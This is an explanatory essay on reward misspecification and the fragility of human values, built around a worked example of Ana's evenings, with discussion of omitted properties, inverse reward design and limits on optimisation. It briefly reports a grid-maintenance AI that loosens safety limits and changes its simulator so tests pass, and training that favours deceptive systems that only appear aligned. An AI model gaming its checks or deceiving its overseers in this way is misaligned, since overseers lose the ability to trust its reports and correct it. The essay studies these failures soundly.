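In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that leaving one property out of a machine's goals could destroy almost everything worthwhile about the future. His main example is boredom, our desire not to keep doing the same thing. He imagines that a mind with nearly every human value except this one would find the best single experience it could and replay it until the end of time.

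Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind that valued enjoyable feelings, but not the things they are about, would feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped nobody. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. He says that several omissions would be this bad, but not all.

The reward function for Ana's evenings could fail in the same way. It scores each evening separately, so without a feature for novelty the same evening gets the highest score every night. Suppose that evening is worth 4 points to her the first time, and each repeat is worth half as much as the one before. However often the machine repeats it, the total never exceeds 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. A hundred different evenings worth 3 points each would total 300.

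Yudkowsky argues that most intelligent machines would explore new options only as much as was efficient, then spend nearly all their time on the best one they had found. People want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which he thinks is a peculiarity of how we evolved.

The post states the conclusion of a long series of earlier posts and doesn't repeat their arguments. Its examples make it plausible that some omissions would be disastrous, but they don't show that a typical omission would be.

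### Why optimising an incomplete list can backfire

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about omissions. They make these assumptions:

- A person cares about several properties, and more of each is always better.
- Resources are limited, and raising any property uses some of them.
- Each property has a lowest possible level.
- The machine's reward function leaves out at least one property and rises with each property it includes.
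- The machine keeps going until it has raised this reward as far as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted property ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted property slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. That would increase its reward, so the state would not be final.

By the second theorem, the machine eventually pushes the person's total value below any given level, whichever properties the list includes, if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet this condition, because each further gain in a listed property is then worth less than what the machine gives up for it. The second is that the lowest possible level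 of an omitted property is bad enough.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers list only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

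If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, the total first rises and then falls below its starting point. Early improvement is therefore poor evidence that a list is complete.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that lowering an omitted property always frees resources, so it leaves out cases where a machine would protect an omitted property because it supports the listed ones. A machine that maximises Ana's pleasure and company, for example, has a reason to keep her fairly healthy, because she would enjoy less and see fewer friends if she were ill. But it would protect her health only as far as that served her pleasure and company, and it would still ignore an illness that began after its planning period.

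### Whether one good can make up for another

Suppose Ana has 12 free hours a week to divide among friends, new activities and rest, and rest isn't on the list. With equal value and diminishing returns for all three, her best division is 4, 4, 4. The machine sees only the first two and chooses 6, 6, 0. The cost depends on how the hours combine into value:

| Value to Ana | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 0 |
|---|---|---|
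| Sum of the hours | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of their square roots | 6 | 4.9 |
| Sum of their logarithms | 4.2 | no lower limit |

With a plain sum, an hour of one thing fully replaces an hour of another, so Ana loses no value from the omission. With square roots, she loses 18%, because extra time with friends partly makes up for the missing rest. With logarithms, nothing can make up for having no rest. The total is −1.0 if she gets 0.01 hours of rest and −5.6 if she gets 0.0001, and it keeps falling as her rest approaches zero.

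Much of the disagreement about fragility is over which of these cases is typical. For most people, going a year without new activities is probably like the square-root case, while going without sleep is more like the logarithmic one. Yudkowsky's boredom example resembles the logarithmic case, because a lack of variety removes most of the value of everything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second condition separates the two cases if we measure rest by what it contributes to Ana's total. That contribution has a lowest level of 0 with square roots but no lowest level with logarithms, so only the logarithmic case allows an unlimited loss. Their recommendation system is like the square-root case, since its total never falls below 14.1.

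How much a longer list helps also depends on the case. With square roots and 20 equally important properties, omitting one loses about 2.5% of the value and omitting ten loses 29%, so adding properties steadily reduces the loss. With logarithms, omitting even one of the 20 can lose all of the value.

An incomplete list can still leave Ana better off than she was. If she previously had only 2 hours for each activity and the machine freed the other 6, her total under square roots would rise from 4.2 to 4.9. Completing the list isn't always enough, because a feature with the wrong shape can do more harm than a missing one. A reward function that adds up weighted hours puts all 12 into the activity with the largest weight, even if rest is on the list, and her total under square roots is then only 3.5.

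### Slightly wrong values

Critics of the fragility argument point out that its examples remove a property completely, as might happen if someone listed human values by hand. A model that learns values from a lot of data may instead get each property slightly wrong. Someone describing a face from memory might forget to mention nostrils, but a model trained on photographs produces faces that look nearly right.

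The difference matters even in the logarithmic case. Suppose the machine gives rest a tenth of its correct weight instead of none. It then divides Ana's hours into about 5.7, 5.7 and 0.6. This is as good for her as 8 hours divided correctly, so the error is equivalent to losing a third of her free time, a serious loss but far from an unlimited one.

However, a model that produces typical faces isn't searching for the highest-scoring image. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites earlier work in which neural networks confidently labelled images that people couldn't recognise. Tien and colleagues' robots often failed in a similar way when they maximised their learned rewards. The comparison with faces is therefore more reassuring about a machine that imitates Ana's good evenings than about one that looks for the best conceivable evening.

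Critics also question whether a machine's mistakes would be permanent. The fragility argument is strongest if a machine suddenly takes control and keeps its original goals. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can still change them, the outcome depends on whether people correct mistakes faster than the systems' influence grows. Companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure partly restrain them. Settling the question would require evidence about how quickly people correct such mistakes, which thought experiments about a fixed list can't provide.

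### A model that already contains the missing concept

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* argues that a machine could learn what people value from other data, in which case it might not need a complete list. Neural networks trained only to predict images often develop a simple internal signal for "tree", such as the activity of one neuron, without being given a definition. Wentworth calls "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarises the information about an object that is relevant to things far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree affects almost nothing elsewhere, so a network can predict well without representing it.

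Wentworth gives a 70% chance that many systems trained for prediction will develop a similarly simple representation of human values. Developers could then train such a system on imperfect data about what people want. Since the system would already have a representation of human values, using it may be the easiest way to fit the data.

He gives this second step a 10–20% chance of working if the first one does, which makes the overall chance about 10%. The data would have to be good enough to identify human values, but too noisy to reveal how people's judgements differ from their values. He says there may be no such middle range of data quality.

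The main objection, which Wentworth largely shares, is that a machine can have a concept without acting on it. Suppose a machine can represent both what is true and what its human judges will believe, and the judges are wrong about 5% of its answers. A scoring rule based on truth matches 95% of their judgements, while one based on their beliefs matches all of them. Training on the judgements therefore favours the second rule, even though the machine has a good concept of truth. Training on the judgements of Lang and Forré's code reviewer, who didn't notice a security flaw, would favour it for the same reason.

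Wentworth expects the most likely failure to be deception, meaning that people could end up selecting systems that appear to do what they want, whether or not the systems do it. His percentages are personal estimates. The network's concept of a tree is weaker evidence about values, because he treats values as a property of people and not as an object like a tree. Ana can use his argument mainly to decide where to look for properties missing from her list. A language model has almost certainly learned about noise, but something still has to prompt it to apply the concept to her restaurants.

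### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much people would have to tell a very capable machine to make a fixed reward function safe. They consider reward functions that depend only on outcomes and that people choose before the machine learns about its environment. The machine then finds the behaviour with the highest expected reward.

One example is a machine that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the machine loosens the safety limits and changes the simulator to keep the tests passing. The machine is dangerous because it is competent. Random code would be unlikely to cause a disaster, because nobody would accept it.

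For an average result at or above a safety threshold V, they prove that the reward function must contain at least

(1/p) × KL(V ‖ v) bits

of information about what people want. Here v is roughly the value that results from pursuing an unrelated goal, with an allowance for its variability. The letter p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the easiest outcome. KL is the same measure of difference as in information gain, applied here to a yes-or-no event with probability V or v.

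With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. Each choice between two options provides at most one bit, so Ana would have to make at least 4 million choices. Still, 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers because they think acceptable outcomes are far rarer than they are here. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding machine might take terabytes, and that people might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

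The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good tells us nothing about any other. Using a list of properties assumes the opposite. If Ana's values were a weighted sum of 20 known features, stating each weight to 10 bits would take only 200 bits, and those weights would be enough to estimate the value of any evening she could have.

Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to known groups of outcomes that share a value, but the groups are still independent of one another. They acknowledge this limitation and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem therefore shows what happens if knowledge about some outcomes doesn't carry over to others, but the main question about Ana's list is how far such knowledge carries over.

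The theorem also doesn't directly cover a system that developers train for a limited time and then stop updating. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system doesn't explicitly maximise a reward once it is in use, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

In economics, an incomplete contract is one that doesn't cover everything that could happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to such contracts. It argues that it is routinely impossible to specify one perfectly, so researchers should design machines that work well even when the specification is imperfect.

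*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes one way to act on a list that may be incomplete, which is to treat a reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass and rewards it for reaching a target while staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. If the robot follows the stated reward literally, it may drive through the lava.

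The method assumes that designers tend to state rewards that work well where they tested them:

P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃).

The row w holds the true weights, φ̃ holds the average feature totals the robot would collect in the test environment by following the stated weights, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing those weights. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The test environment had no lava, so its feature total is zero and every weight on lava fits equally well. The robot therefore keeps many possible reward functions, including some with a large penalty for lava.

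It then picks the route with the best worst-case score under those functions. Suppose noise is on Ana's list but every restaurant in her town is equally quiet, so her choices fit any weight on it. In another town, a quiet restaurant has food worth 4 points to her. A loud one has food worth 5, but is 3 units noisier than anywhere at home. The machine considers three possible weights on noise:

| Weight on noise | Quiet restaurant | Loud restaurant |
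|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 5 |
| Worst case | 4 | 2 |

If she chooses by the average score, she will pick the loud restaurant. This is no more cautious than using a single weight of 0, because the average weight is 0 and the average score is the score under that weight. But she will pick the quiet restaurant if she chooses by the worst case.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other cautious rules, such as preferring actions whose scores vary little between the sampled reward functions. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) works with any set of possible true rewards whose probabilities a computer can update, so it isn't limited to weighted sums.

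Caution also makes the machine avoid unfamiliar things that Ana would love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that stays away from a giant pot of gold. The worst case also depends on where the scale starts. If we count noise from the loud restaurant's level, the quiet one has −3 units and scores 7, 4 and 1, while the loud one scores 5 every time. A machine using the worst-case rule now picks the loud restaurant, although the difference between the two scores under each weight hasn't changed. Researchers therefore need to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results in preliminary tests with the average features from the original environment, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

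The method can help with an unnamed property only if the data contain some information about it. In a harder test, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw numbers describing each square. It could still avoid lava, because some of the possible rewards based on those numbers would penalise lava. But all the methods did worse when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target.

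Ana's list works like that program. If it reduces a restaurant to price, food and company, every reward function built on the list ignores noise, and they can all rank the same wrong restaurant first. Keeping a fuller description of each situation alongside the list makes it possible to notice when a restaurant is unlike the ones in the data.

### Limiting how hard the machine optimises

A machine can also stay close to behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. In one version, which Marklund and colleagues analyse, the machine starts with a set of ordinary plans and makes each one more likely according to its score:

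new probability ∝ original probability × exp(λ × score).

λ sets how hard the machine optimises. When λ is 0, the machine ignores the scores, and as λ rises, it picks the highest-scoring plan more often. Suppose 90% of Ana's usual evenings are ordinary, with a learned score and true value both equal to 2. Almost all the others are good, with both equal to 4. One in 100,000 is a strange evening that the model scores at 8, although its true value to her is −10.

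| λ | Chance of the strange evening | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.7% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 94% | −9.2 |

Moderate optimisation helps Ana because good evenings become more common while the strange one stays rare. Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They prove that some reward function and some value of λ improve on the starting behaviour, however little information people provide, as long as some of the best starting plans turn out better than others.

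The proof doesn't show which λ to use. We can find the best row of the table only because we know the true values. The average learned score rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to identify that row. Developers often limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its earlier version or by stopping training early. Both methods give up some benefit, and a machine that stays close to what people already do is less likely to find a cure that no person has thought of.

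Another option is to limit the machine's side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine keeps every omitted property exactly as it was, improving the listed ones can't make the person worse off. If Ana starts with 6, 2 and 4 hours, the machine could move two hours from friends to new activities but would have to leave her 4 hours of rest alone. It is hard, though, to protect properties that nobody has named. Researchers have tried penalising any large change to the world, but this also prevents useful changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this approach to remain hard to apply reliably.

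### Continuing to ask people

A list doesn't have to be complete if people can revise it before an omission does much harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version, a person regularly looks at the state of the world and either gives the machine a new reward function or switches it off. Each new function should cover the properties where extra resources would currently do the most good.

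They also combine this with keeping the other properties fixed. The person lists only two properties at a time, the one where more resources would help most and the one where they would help least. Suppose Ana starts with 8, 3 and 1 hours, and value is a sum of square roots. The division then changes as follows:

1. The machine balances the first and third, giving 4.5, 3 and 4.5.
2. It balances the first two, giving 3.75, 3.75 and 4.5.
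3. It balances the second and third, giving 3.75, 4.125 and 4.125.

Further rounds bring the hours as close to 4, 4, 4 as we like, although the machine never has more than two properties on its list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach reaches the best possible result under their assumptions.

Those assumptions are hard to meet. The machine must not waste resources, or it could ruin an omitted property for a tiny gain before the next review. If that might happen, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. In the version without fixed properties, the machine must also change the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond. And it must not interfere with their ability to change its goals.

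The person also has to notice which omitted property has become scarce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, and a machine that keeps several reward functions can ask whenever they disagree. But if none of them includes the missing property, they may all agree and the machine won't ask. Regular reviews can catch some of these cases, but they take up Ana's time. She would notice a loud restaurant in one evening, but it might take her months to notice that she sees less of her sister.
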